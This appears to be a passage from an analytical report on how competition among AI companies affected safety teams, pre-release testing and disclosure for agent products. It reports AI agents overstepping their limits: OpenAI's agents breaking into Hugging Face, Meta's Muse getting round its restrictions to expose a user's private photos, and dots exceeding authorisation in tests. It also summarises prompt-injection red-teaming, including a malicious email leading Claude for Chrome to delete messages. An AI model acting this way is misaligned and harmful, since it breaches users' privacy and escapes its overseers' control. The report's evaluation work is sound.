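The earlier arrangement wasn't independent either. Altman oversaw safety himself until the spring of 2026, when he handed it to Chen so that he could concentrate on raising money and building data centres, according to *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an article on the small website Intelligibberish that relays a report by The Information. A chief executive has at least as strong a commercial interest in a launch as a head of research does, but Altman could settle a dispute between the two departments without belonging to either.

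Heidecke was one of many executives who left that year. Fidji Simo, who ran the product business, left because of illness. Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced their departures in August. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. Axios' sources described the personnel changes as strategy, and one called them an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Because heads of sales and product left as well as heads of safety, the departures alone can't show that OpenAI was pushing out people who objected to launches. Constant turnover can still weaken safety work, because a new head needs time to learn which promised tests are running late.

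### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in October 2023 to look for catastrophic risks in its most advanced models and plan safeguards before release. The team studied persuasion, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models' ability to copy themselves or adapt without human help. It also helped write the company's rules for evaluating and monitoring more capable models.

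In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams took over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic to lead Preparedness, moved to work on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). Engadget reported that OpenAI described the change as "streamlining" before its share sale.

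OpenAI denies disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, "our head of safety". Constantin (2026) later added this denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing. She also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed that the work had been divided by subject. Apparently nobody lost their job in the reorganization.

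OpenAI still assigns people to each of the main risks, so the disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest. It is unclear whether those people form a team with a shared budget and a leader who works only on Preparedness. OpenAI's statement names Jain, who runs all of safety, and no separate head of Preparedness.

This matters because some risks span more than one subject. Suppose the cyber specialists find that a model can break into poorly protected servers but judge the damage to be limited. The self-improvement specialists find that it can run its own experiments for days but see little danger because it has no way to get more chips. A model with both abilities might be able to steal the computing power it needs. Constantin writes that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain could still put the findings together if she has the time and sees both reports before the launch.

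The reported reason for the new structure is more troubling than the structure itself. If OpenAI's leaders did treat the assessment of catastrophic risks as something to streamline so that the company could concentrate on ChatGPT, commercial priorities changed how it organised safety work. But that reason comes from the report whose main claim OpenAI disputes. The evidence would be much stronger if the reason appeared in a memo, as Chen's reasons for the July merger did.

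### Earlier influence or less independence

OpenAI's best argument for merging research and safety is that separate safety teams often get involved too late. A safety researcher who works with the people training a model can object to a risky method before they have spent months on it. After the Superalignment team closed in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating it from other researchers may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it encouraged an us-against-them attitude.

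The same article also gives critics reason for doubt. The 2024 structure appeared to give Altman more direct power, and a new committee advising the board on safety consisted of Altman and three other directors. Someone who works beside the developers may also come to share their deadlines and may depend on them for promotion.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, during an investigation into a leak about its model designs. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation of what they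 had mishandled. OpenAI also spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Before the firings, Balesni had considerable access to decision-makers. He and others proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and he discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. He had also posted a similar proposal in an internal channel that included Pachocki. Chen had promised this kind of early influence, although access doesn't show that anyone acted on the advice.

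The dispute also shows how one executive can have conflicting duties. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Both concerns were legitimate, but Glaese was responsible for protecting research secrets as well as for safety, and OpenAI allowed only a limited inquiry. A safety chief with no responsibility for research might have weighed the two concerns the same way, but would have had less reason to favour secrecy.

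In October David Robinson resigned too. He had helped write OpenAI's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It did halt a release that September, two months after merging research and safety under one executive, so the merger hadn't removed its ability to stop a launch.

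On present evidence, the merger could well improve product testing, where safety staff and developers need to work closely. It poses a greater risk to work not tied to a product launch, such as Superalignment's research, and to advice that executives may not want. OpenAI has records that would show whether either effect occurred.

| Record | Pattern that would suggest earlier influence | Pattern that would suggest lost independence |
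|---|---|---|
| Dates when safety staff first tested each model | They started earlier in development after July 2026 | They started at the same stage but had less time before launch |
| Objections to launches | Developers changed the model or delayed it in response | Research executives overruled more objections than before |
| Applications for computing power | Safety projects won approval about as often as other research | Executives mainly refused safety projects with no product attached |
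| Assignments of people from the closed teams | They were still doing safety work a year later | They had moved to general research or product work |
| Pay and promotion reviews | Managers rewarded people who found serious faults | Managers rewarded people for meeting launch dates |

A simple count of safety staff's objections would be misleading. If they really work with developers from the start, they should have fewer objections at the end because the developers will already have fixed many of the problems. But staff who fear for their jobs will also object less, and Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. To distinguish between these causes, someone outside the chain of command would have to retest a sample of models and count the serious faults that staff had missed or left out of their reports.

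OpenAI has begun to let outsiders assess its safety systems. In a pilot, researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, did this work inside the company. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

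## Google, Microsoft and Anthropic compared

Meta and OpenAI moved resources towards their main language models after rivals overtook them, and both broke up safety teams. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic differ enough to show whether this happens more widely. Google owned two of the world's leading AI research labs before ChatGPT existed and can pay for them from its search profits. Microsoft sells office software and for years got its most capable models from OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company devoted to AI safety, which now depends heavily on selling coding agents.

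### Google merges its research labs

Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014 and ran it separately from Google Brain, its own AI lab in California. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged them into Google DeepMind and put Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, in charge. In a note to employees titled *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that a single team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and build more capable systems more safely. In a separate note published by Google DeepMind, Hassabis called for greater speed and simpler decisions.

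Pichai's message didn't name a rival, but Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. ChatGPT had come out less than five months earlier. Nolan (2026) recounts in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google responded to it by declaring a "code red". Running two similar labs was probably inefficient long before ChatGPT, but Google had tolerated it for nine years, so competition best explains the merger's timing.

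In April 2024 Google moved the remaining teams that built large models from its Google Research division to Google DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai said this would bring together the work that needs the most computing power. Google Research kept quantum computing, basic work on algorithms and machine learning, and applied science. That October the team behind the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, also joined Google DeepMind. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) expected the move to speed up launches of new models and improve feedback.

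Google gave its chatbot to Hassabis, the head of its research lab, whereas Meta had taken its main language model away from its lab. In principle, Hassabis was free to protect slow projects, but he also had to meet the immediate demands of an app that had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026. After the merger, Sifted raised doubts about what would happen to researchers whose work was further from commercial use.

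### Keeping results from rivals

In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others. The blocked papers included some that revealed sensitive details of Gemini or compared it unfavourably with competitors. Google DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

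This is close to what Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's work on corporate science predicts. Google researchers invented and published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most of its competitors. But Google was late to profit from it, as Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes. That experience gives Google good reason to keep its next such idea to itself.

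A company can publish less without doing less research. Secrecy could make Google more willing to pay for long-term work, because competitors would no longer get the results for free. But scientists build their careers on publications, and some left Google DeepMind over the restrictions. ITdaily also reports, without giving figures, that teams working on Gemini products had better access to resources than research teams did. OpenAI's researchers describe a similar advantage for work on language models.

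Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose company Iris.ai builds AI tools for science, doubts that Google would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. That seems too pessimistic, because the tightest limits the scientists described were on generative AI, and AlphaFold is as unlike a chatbot as the scientific work that Meta's FAIR still publishes.

The limits did affect some research that matters for safety. Google DeepMind reportedly blocked papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems because it didn't want to seem hostile. If its researchers warned the affected company privately, that company's customers lost little. But a weakness in one company's model often exists in others, and without the paper, other developers couldn't check their own models for it.

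### The push for coding agents

Until 2025 Google was mainly competing over chatbots. An engineer at Google DeepMind told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI on chat, while rivals moved ahead in coding and agents.

In 2026 Google DeepMind set up a team to improve Gemini at long programming tasks, partly because Google's researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better, according to The Decoder. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in a memo quoted by TechRadar that they "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". Google was also bringing together some of its scattered coding projects to catch up, according to Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026).

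This change supports the first link more clearly than any other at Google, because it concerns agents specifically and a senior figure described the gap in writing. The evidence for the second link is weaker. Sebastian Borgeaud, who led the new team, previously ran pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a Gemini model. His move took an expert away from general model training, but it doesn't show that Google moved people from long-term research to coding agents.

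Google also had less need to hurry than its competitors. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic almost need to have the best model to survive, while Google could do well without it because it also owns chips, data centres and popular products. Google still hurried, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks "because it is a race" and said that people were burning out.

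On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini, frontier research and the app, and now reports directly to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way to speed up work on new models while Hassabis concentrated on AGI and science.

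Others saw a loss of independence for the London lab. Insider.gr's *Google* cites the Financial Times' view that Google wanted to turn a scientific research culture into an AI product business. In *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, Love, Ghaffary and colleagues also connect the change to competition but describe an ordinary management problem as well. Since the merger, researchers on two continents had been working on the same models, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places. Google told Nolan that power was not moving to California and that Google DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

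Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thinks the announcement changed little because Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab day to day. This view has merit, since Pichai had made him chief AI architect in June 2025 to lead the development of AI products, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). In November 2026, after new Gemini models had put Google back at the top of several rankings, Kavukcuoglu credited investments the company had chosen six or seven months earlier, as he told Morris in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*. That puts the decisions in April or May, around the time of the coding push and well before the reshuffle, so Google seems to have changed its priorities before it reorganised.

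Kavukcuoglu also said that Google's strategy hadn't changed and that leading in frontier AI was its top priority. He acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from frontier language models. Hassabis therefore remains a powerful supporter of long-term science at Alphabet, but he no longer runs the lab that trains its largest models.

Google has also lost some of the people who did that science. David Silver, a distinguished researcher in London, left to found a start-up. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues went to Anthropic. Staff who spoke to Nolan blamed the departures on aggressive recruiting, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public. Competition can therefore weaken a long-term research programme even if nobody cuts its budget.

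### Google's responsibility staff

In an April 2024 reorganisation, Google moved the responsible-AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved others to its central Trust and Safety team, where Pichai said it was investing more in testing. OpenAI and Meta gave much the same reason for moving their safety staff closer to the developers.

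In September 2026 Google moved an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some employees feared the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds a concern about access.

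TecnoAndroid's *Google sposta 90 dipendenti del team AI responsabile* reports that the number of staff didn't change and that an internal email presented the move as an organisational adjustment. The team studies AI's risks and its effects on society, and much of that work ends up in discussions with governments. Other Google staff, including those in Trust and Safety, also test models, so the company didn't move all its safety work into a lobbying department.

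Still, Google can't easily defend both moves with the same argument. If responsibility staff needed to be near the developers in 2024, they presumably needed it more in 2026, when agents were harder to test. Google (2026) described its responsible-AI work as "fully embedded" in product development and research. The 2026 move takes the team out of Kavukcuoglu's chain of command, so the person who has to deliver Gemini no longer controls the team members' promotions. But their new managers are responsible for Google's standing with governments and may not welcome a frank report on a dangerous model. The effect on safety depends mostly on whether the team still gets models well before launch and whether it can delay a launch.

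None of the stated reasons involves a rival, so the move is weak evidence that competition reduces safety work. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google published weeks after the model became available, is also weak evidence. At least one departure had a different cause. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June 2026 over a contract that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks.

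### Microsoft

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, Platformer reported. The team helped engineers and designers apply the company's AI principles to products. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left seven. John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the team at the time that Microsoft's top executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

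Companies seldom give such a reason so openly. Montgomery told the people affected by the cut that it was directly connected to the speed of product launches, which makes his explanation stronger evidence for the third link than anything from Google. It also complicates the usual story that companies rush to catch up with rivals. He gave it a month before ChatGPT came out, when Microsoft had early access to OpenAI's models and wanted to use that advantage before others could respond. A company that is ahead can therefore feel the same pressure as one that is behind, as the race models predict when the lead is small.

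Cost cutting was probably part of the reason for the final closure, which came during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people. Microsoft also kept most of its responsible-AI work. Its Office of Responsible AI continued to set rules for the whole company, and product teams had their own specialists. In May 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time.

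Seven people are about 2% of that number. The team's former members argued that they had done a job nobody else did, because product teams often didn't know how to apply the central office's principles. The headcounts don't show whether the specialists inside the product teams could do that job equally well.

Microsoft has since separated its consumer products from its most ambitious AI research. In March 2024 it created a division called Microsoft AI under Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, to run its Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. Suleyman added a superintelligence team in November 2025, with goals that included medical care and discoveries in clean energy. In March 2026 Microsoft moved Copilot into its own division under Jacob Andreou, who reports to chief executive Satya Nadella. Suleyman kept the superintelligence work.

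Google had put its chatbot and its frontier research under the same leader, while Microsoft separated them, so competition evidently doesn't force companies into one structure. Microsoft's arrangement resembles the separation that Holmström and Milgrom recommend for work that is hard to measure, and it could protect long-term research. But Microsoft AI released seven models of its own in June 2026, including one for images and one for code. If Suleyman's researchers have to keep supplying models like these, they will have product deadlines even though someone else runs the products.

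### Anthropic's case for competing

Anthropic competes for an unusual reason. Its leaders believe that powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it, and that safety researchers need to study the most capable models. Those models are extremely expensive to train, and sales pay for the training. The leaders also hope that a successful company with high safety standards will push others to adopt similar ones, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calls a "race to the top".

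If this is right, the first two links could hold without the third. Anthropic would respond to rivals and put money into agents, and its safety researchers would end up with more resources, provided enough of the extra revenue reached them. Anthropic's total spending on computing is a poor measure of whether it does, because it covers chips used to serve customers as well as chips used for safety experiments. A breakdown of that spending would be more useful evidence than revenue growth.

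Anthropic's early history partly supports its account. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, which may have let OpenAI take the lead with ChatGPT. Anthropic began to offer Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. Anthropic did give up a commercial opportunity, but a rival's launch helped end its restraint.

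Anthropic has moved faster since then. Claude Code began as an internal tool in late 2024 and reached the public as a preview in February 2025. Cowork, an agent for office tasks such as organising files and drafting documents, came out in January 2026. Its developers said they had built it in about a week and a half, with Claude writing most of the code. That month Anthropic also expanded Labs, its group for experimental products, and moved its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, into it.

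A short build doesn't prove that the testing was poor. Cowork uses the same underlying technology as Claude Code, as Nolan notes, and Anthropic had been watching people use Claude Code for almost a year. But a programmer who gives an agent access to files often has a backup and some idea of what can go wrong, while an office worker may have neither, so tests designed for programmers don't fully cover office workers. When building takes days, testing can easily become the slowest part of a launch.

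The argument about influence is easier to check, because other companies' reactions are public. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world needed a way to slow or pause AI development, and OpenAI made a similar statement less than a week later. OpenAI announced plans to sell shares the same day, so it may have had its own reasons to appear responsible. In September, Altman and Amodei promised to give outside evaluators early access to their systems.

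Anthropic's success has also made its rivals hurry. It was the main reason for Google's coding push. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, which was also rushing to catch up in coding, closed its video generator to free computing power for other models. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI set one of its models to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had solved it.

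A dispute with the US military showed that Anthropic's example had limited influence on other companies. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed deals for classified work, taking business that Anthropic had been willing to lose over a principle. Some of them may have disagreed with the restrictions, in which case no example would have persuaded them.

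In the economic models, another competitor usually makes a race more dangerous, but a firm that convincingly commits to caution can slow its rivals. Anthropic has paused some training, but rivals could see its coding revenue much more clearly than how long it would hold back. So far, its products have probably changed rivals' behaviour more than its caution has.

| | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic |
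|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation | Merged two labs in 2023, added the Gemini app in 2024 and changed the lab's leader in 2026 | Closed its ethics and society team in 2023 and separated Copilot from superintelligence work in 2026 | Expanded its group for experimental products in 2026 |
| Stated reason | Faster progress and simpler decisions | For the 2022 cuts to the ethics team, pressure to launch OpenAI's models quickly | For competing at all, to pay for safety research and influence rivals |
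| Effect on long-term research | Less open publication and the loss of senior scientists; change in computing power unclear | A new team with distant goals that may also have to supply products | Gained scientists from Google; share of spending unclear |
| Effect on safety staff | About 90 people moved to global affairs, with no change in numbers | Lost a team of seven; nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI in 2023 | Gained specialists from OpenAI; share of the workforce unclear |
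| Quality of the evidence | Good on priorities, weaker on resources, where it comes mainly from anonymous staff | Good on the motive for the 2022 cuts, weak on their effects | Good on rivals' reactions, weak on safety spending |

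## Agent launches and the safety information published with them

Outsiders can learn more about a company's testing from its launches than from its reorganisations, because launch dates are public and some companies publish test results with the product. This evidence mainly concerns the third link, the effect of a company's resources on its safety work before launch. Even there, the evidence is indirect, because a company can run tests that it doesn't publish.

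### Launches from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Other companies followed with agents that use a web browser, and later with personal assistants that keep working while the user is away. For each launch, the table gives the time since the closest earlier product from another developer, and the safety information about the agent itself. "None found" means a search found no public document. The dates and access limits come from company announcements and press reports.

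| Product | Launch | Closest earlier rival | Access at launch | Published safety information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use (Anthropic) | 22 October 2024 | First from a frontier developer | Developers, as a public beta | Card for the underlying model and a post on the new risks |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 23 January 2025 | Computer use, 13 weeks | US subscribers to the $200 Pro plan | System card the same day |
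| Comet (Perplexity) | 9 July 2025 | Operator, 24 weeks | Subscribers to the $200 Max plan and invited users | None found |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 July 2025 | Comet, 1 week | Paying subscribers | System card the same day |
| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | Late August 2025 | ChatGPT agent, 6 weeks | 1,000 Max subscribers | Prompt-injection results in the announcement |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google) | 7 October 2025 | Claude for Chrome, 6 weeks | Developers, as a preview | Agent-specific card |
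| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 21 October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, 2 weeks | Mac users, with agent mode for paying subscribers | No card of its own found |
| Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | 12 January 2026 | ChatGPT Atlas, 12 weeks | Max subscribers with Macs | No card of its own found |
| Muse (Meta) | 8 September 2026 | OpenClaw, about 7 months after it became widely known | Adults in the US | Safeguards described, no test results found |
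| Dots (OpenAI) | 29 September 2026 | Muse, 3 weeks | Pro and Business Premium subscribers in some markets | Safeguards and test findings |
| Muse Wonder (Meta), a model for agents | October 2026 | Dots, under 5 weeks | Developers, with paying Muse users to follow | Safety framework, with a detailed report to follow |

A short gap between rival launches doesn't show that a company rushed. Capelouto's *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (2026) presents Dots as a rival to Meta's agent, but OpenAI can hardly have built and tested it in the 21 days after Muse came out. According to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI announced Dots at its annual developer conference, so the conference schedule may have influenced the date more than Meta's launch did.

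Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, a free agent that anyone can run and modify. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had put off the launch in April, about five months before Muse came out, because it needed more time for security. He said the extra work had helped Muse "cross the threshold" of safety for release, according to BOL News' *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments*. But employees were still reporting serious faults in the week of the launch. In one case, Muse got round its restrictions and exposed a user's private iCloud photos after someone asked it to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party.

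Companies often present limited access as a precaution, but the limits vary widely. Anthropic let 1,000 people try Claude for Chrome. Meta opened Muse to adults in one country, according to *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). By late November, people in the US and Canada had downloaded it 11 million times, according to The Week's *Muse*. A small trial protects people from common faults but can miss rare ones. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 would probably not appear among 1,000 people, but would affect about 110 of 11 million.

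Muse and Dots have similar safeguards. Each agent has its own cloud computer, and users choose which apps it can reach. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) describes a second agent, Sentinel, that checks whether the user has authorised Muse's online actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts. Three weeks is too short for OpenAI to have copied all this, so both companies most likely expected customers to demand it. Competition may have encouraged this safety work, as Tsoy's model predicts for everyday failures.

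The companies differ more in what they published about tests. OpenAI had people try to hijack dots and extract private information from them. Mint's *OpenAI's Dots can act on your behalf* reports that the tests found some moderately serious cases in which a dot exceeded its authorisation, but no severe breaches or theft of data. OpenAI also said that dots needed to improve at handling sensitive disclosures and at asking for confirmation. When Meta released Muse Wonder in October, it did not say whether agents running on the model had behaved erratically in tests, according to Xataka. It did say that it had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, but refusing such requests does not prevent an agent from making mistakes such as deleting the wrong files.

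### The AI Agent Index

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, provides the most systematic evidence on disclosure. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidate products, compared the list with others and consulted two experts on Chinese products. To be included, a product had to be an agent that the public could use for general tasks without programming skills. It also had to be prominent, based on its search traffic, its popularity among programmers, or its developer, which had to be worth at least $1 billion, belong to certain industry groups or have signed certain safety commitments. Thirty products met all the criteria.

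Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in total, on subjects ranging from price to emergency stops. Each researcher filled in the same fields for all 30 products to keep the standard consistent. At least one other person reviewed every entry. The team read public documents and tried some demonstrations, but ran no safety tests. It found no information for 227 fields, or 17%.

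The gaps were much larger on safety. The Index has eight safety fields per product, and 135 of the 240 entries were empty.

| Type of product | Safety entries | Empty | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 96 | 42 | 44% |
| Browser and device agents | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Business platforms | 104 | 69 | 66% |
| All products | 240 | 135 | 56% |

The four products with agent-specific system cards were ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the Index's case studies counts only two, omitting the coding agents, perhaps because OpenAI published Codex's card as an addendum to a model's card.

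Developers published no internal safety test results for 25 products. They published task performance scores for nine products, often without any safety results. Companies can advertise high task scores, but publishing failed safety tests mainly helps their competitors win customers.

Business platforms did better on security certificates, which show that a company follows standard rules for protecting data. Only five of the 30 products had no such certificate or other compliance standard on record. Large customers routinely ask for these certificates when buying, so companies have a commercial reason to get them. The certificates reveal little about whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction on a web page.

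### Missing results and missing tests

An empty entry in the Index is weak evidence that a company skipped a test. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they could find no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. For example, HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had an outside firm, Packetlabs, try to break into its Breeze agents, but it published neither the method nor the results. If HubSpot had also not disclosed the firm's involvement, outsiders would have had no sign that the test took place.

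Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold results. A detailed account of an agent's weaknesses could help attackers, and a customer who later loses money could use it in court. Some developers may have tested the underlying model thoroughly and assumed that was enough. The Index excludes those tests because its researchers recorded only what applied to the agent.

A developer's failure to publish test results may be only weak evidence that it hasn't tested its agent thoroughly. As an invented example, if half of all agent developers test thoroughly, 40% of those publish their results, and 5% of the others publish something that looks similar, then learning that a developer has published nothing lowers the chance that it tested thoroughly from 50% to 39%.

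The way the industry builds agents also leaves gaps in safety testing that are unrelated to competition. Almost all the products outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A business platform adds its own software to one of these models, and its client then connects the agent to email or customer records. The platform can't foresee every use, and the client can't inspect the model. When a test hasn't been done, each company can reasonably think that another was responsible for it.

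### How long companies test

Shorter testing would be better evidence for the third link than missing documents. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to evaluate new models from months to days. The newspaper, which spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, connected the change with competitive pressure. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release.

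OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation works well for some tests. A computer can run thousands of known prompt injections overnight, which might take a team of people weeks. But it is less useful for finding dangers nobody has thought of, and the GPT-4 tester's two months suggest that this kind of search can take a long time. A company that automates its tests could therefore finish sooner and cover the known risks better, but still be more likely to miss a new one.

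Months of testing an early version may reveal less about a product than two weeks with the finished one. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI states that more than 100 outside testers had access to GPT-4o for several months before its release in 2024. They worked with versions from different stages of training, some of which had fewer safeguards than the final model. The Financial Times' sources complained that OpenAI often ran safety tests on an earlier version than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical.

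METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported that it had access to o3 three weeks before release and to GPT-5 about four weeks before its release in the summer of 2025. It described the time for o3 as relatively short. Both periods are longer than the few days that some testers reported, but much shorter than the six months for GPT-4. OpenAI may have given other evaluators more or less time.

By late 2026 OpenAI was presenting its testing as a reason for slower releases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a policy under which a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI introduced stricter requirements after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The policy is evidence that an incident can make a company do more safety work even while rivals keep launching products. To judge how much more, outsiders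 would need to know how many days and staff OpenAI devoted to each model before and after July.

### System cards that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google called the first version experimental and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available, which happened in June. The card was early by that rule, but the public had been using the model without one since March.

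OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, to Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025. It published the system card on 25 February, as it extended access to more customers. The *deep research system card* describes how outside testers tried prompt injections and other ways around the agent's safeguards, and got past some of its refusals. It also states that OpenAI had tested the agent before giving it to Pro subscribers. The delay kept early customers from reading the results, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did the tests late.

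Both delays came in early 2025, when Google and OpenAI were releasing models and agents in quick succession. The specialists who write a card also run the tests, so a company in a hurry may well put the card off. If the tests are complete, writing the card is also the safety task a company can postpone with the least danger to users.

A card published on time still goes out of date as the product changes. On 9 November 2026, Meta brought Muse to smartwatches and OpenAI let a dot work on several of its user's computers, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). Each new connection gives an agent more opportunities to do damage, so a card from September may not cover what the product can do by November. Companies could address this by publishing safety information continuously. After criticism of its safety record, OpenAI set up the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web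 page that Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes as a place for test results between launches. However, the hub's results are for models, and a new connection changes the agent without changing the model.

Another remedy is to limit what the new feature can do. Anthropic had done this a few days earlier with a personal-finance feature for Claude. It can read a user's bank and card accounts but can't move or invest money, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Updates* (2026). A successful prompt injection could still reveal the user's finances, but it could not take money through that connection.

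### A browser agent with a known weakness

Anthropic was unusually clear about the risk of attacks when it released Claude for Chrome in August 2025. Its announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, reports results from 123 test cases based on 29 kinds of attack. Without special safeguards, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. In one case, a malicious email led the agent to delete the user's messages without asking.

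Anthropic then required the agent to ask before high-risk actions such as purchases, blocked it from financial sites and some other categories of website, and added classifiers to detect suspicious instructions. The attack success rate fell to 11.2%. On a smaller set of four attacks designed for browsers, it fell from 35.7% to zero.

An 11.2% attack success rate is a large improvement but still too high for an agent with access to someone's email. If a user's agent meets one such attack a month, and each attack has the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 96% without the safeguards and 76% with them. The figures apply only to deliberate attacks, which most users would meet less than once a month, but a criminal who found a working attack could try it on many people.

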